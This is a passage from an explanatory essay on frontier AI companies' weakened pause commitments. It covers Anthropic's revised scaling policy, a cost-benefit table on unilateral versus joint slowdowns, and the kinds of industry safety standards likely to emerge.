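Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. It makes no such promise when its rivals are close behind and either careless or secretive. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy leaves out the most likely case.

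Evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If there were five relevant rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of proving that it was careful enough, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33% (0.8⁵). A single uncooperative company would release Anthropic from this promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, took significant responsibility for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. He also accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had given up the option of changing course. The company still says it is free to pause when it thinks it should, and its six-week training delay shows that it sometimes acts alone. But this freedom does not commit Anthropic to pausing,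 so outsiders cannot hold it to a pause.

The other companies' promises have similar weaknesses. The institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all endorsed the option of a joint pause, but the institute noted that nobody had defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

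### Is belief or competition the obstacle?

Disbelief in the risk is not the only obstacle to a common standard. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept that a catastrophe is possible, yet all three companies weakened their pledges. Jacob Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

A variation on the first example shows why. Suppose that one company slowing down alone would remove only 5% of the risk, because its rivals would continue, while all of them slowing down together would remove 60%. Slowing down alone would cost a company $20 billion because it would lose customers to rivals, while slowing down with the others would cost it $10 billion in delayed sales.

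| | Slowing down alone | Slowing down together |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Value to a company that puts the risk at 10% | $5 billion | $60 billion |
| Value to a company that puts the risk at 0.1% | $0.05 billion | $0.6 billion |

The worried company should refuse to slow down alone but welcome a joint slowdown, while the sceptic should refuse both. Competition therefore keeps worried companies from binding themselves alone, whereas sceptical ones might reject a joint deal because they think the risk is low. Even the worried company might cheat on the deal if it could take $20 billion of business from rivals that had slowed down while adding only $5 billion in expected harm. This incentive to cheat is why Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and why a joint slowdown would need inspectors.

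Amodei has behaved much like the worried company. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if others didn't, and he then asked for laws that could block its models and everyone else's. Mark Zuckerberg looks more like the sceptic because he rejects even a coordinated slowdown. But a company trying to catch up could take the same position whatever it believed about the risk.

Competition is also a convenient excuse, because nobody can check what a company would have done without rivals. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies are to blame for the race because they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound them all. Anthropic has a partial defence because it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, although such laws burden a developer far less than a pause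 would. The institute's reviewers found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. If a company wanted to slow down and only its rivals prevented it, it should have been lobbying hard for a law that slowed them all.

People who are worried about catastrophic risk still disagree about what to do about it. Amodei sees the rivalry with China as a reason not to halt, while Lifland's group sees it as a reason to stop early and negotiate. Persuading everyone that the risk was 10% would not resolve that disagreement.

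### What kind of standard is likely?

A minimum standard would require every developer to pass the same few checks before release, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to protect its model weights and report serious incidents. This is the most likely kind of agreement, because most developers already do some of it, sceptics have commercial reasons to accept it, and governments have begun to demand parts of it. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says that laws in California, New York and Illinois are moving the country toward a common baseline. OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into criteria outside assessors can check (OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). But a minimum that developers set by consent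 will probably stay close to what the least worried of them would do anyway, and only a government is likely to raise it much.

Developers will probably work under several rival standards for the next few years, because Europe, China and the American states are each writing their own rules. This may matter less than it seems, because rival standards can require nearly the same things, as the two codes for gene synthesis did. The rules are most likely to differ in substance on open weights. If one country lets a developer publish a model that another country would have blocked, people in both countries can download it.

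A single strict standard would require every developer to show that its models have no dangerous aims, or would limit how fast developers could improve AI. Developers are very unlikely to adopt one voluntarily. Zuckerberg has refused a joint slowdown, there is no agreed test for a model's aims, and Anthropic will not unconditionally follow its own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough, with different countries using similar standards of evidence. That would take laws in several countries and some agreement between the United States and China.

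A strict standard could also grow out of a minimum one. Hassabis designed his review body to start with voluntary reviews, which could later become compulsory, and to coordinate a slowdown if the danger justified it. But a sceptic who expects the rules to tighten has a reason to oppose even the first voluntary review. Governments could make the minimum easier to accept by fixing its scope in law, as Amodei suggests, so that any stricter rule would need a new vote.
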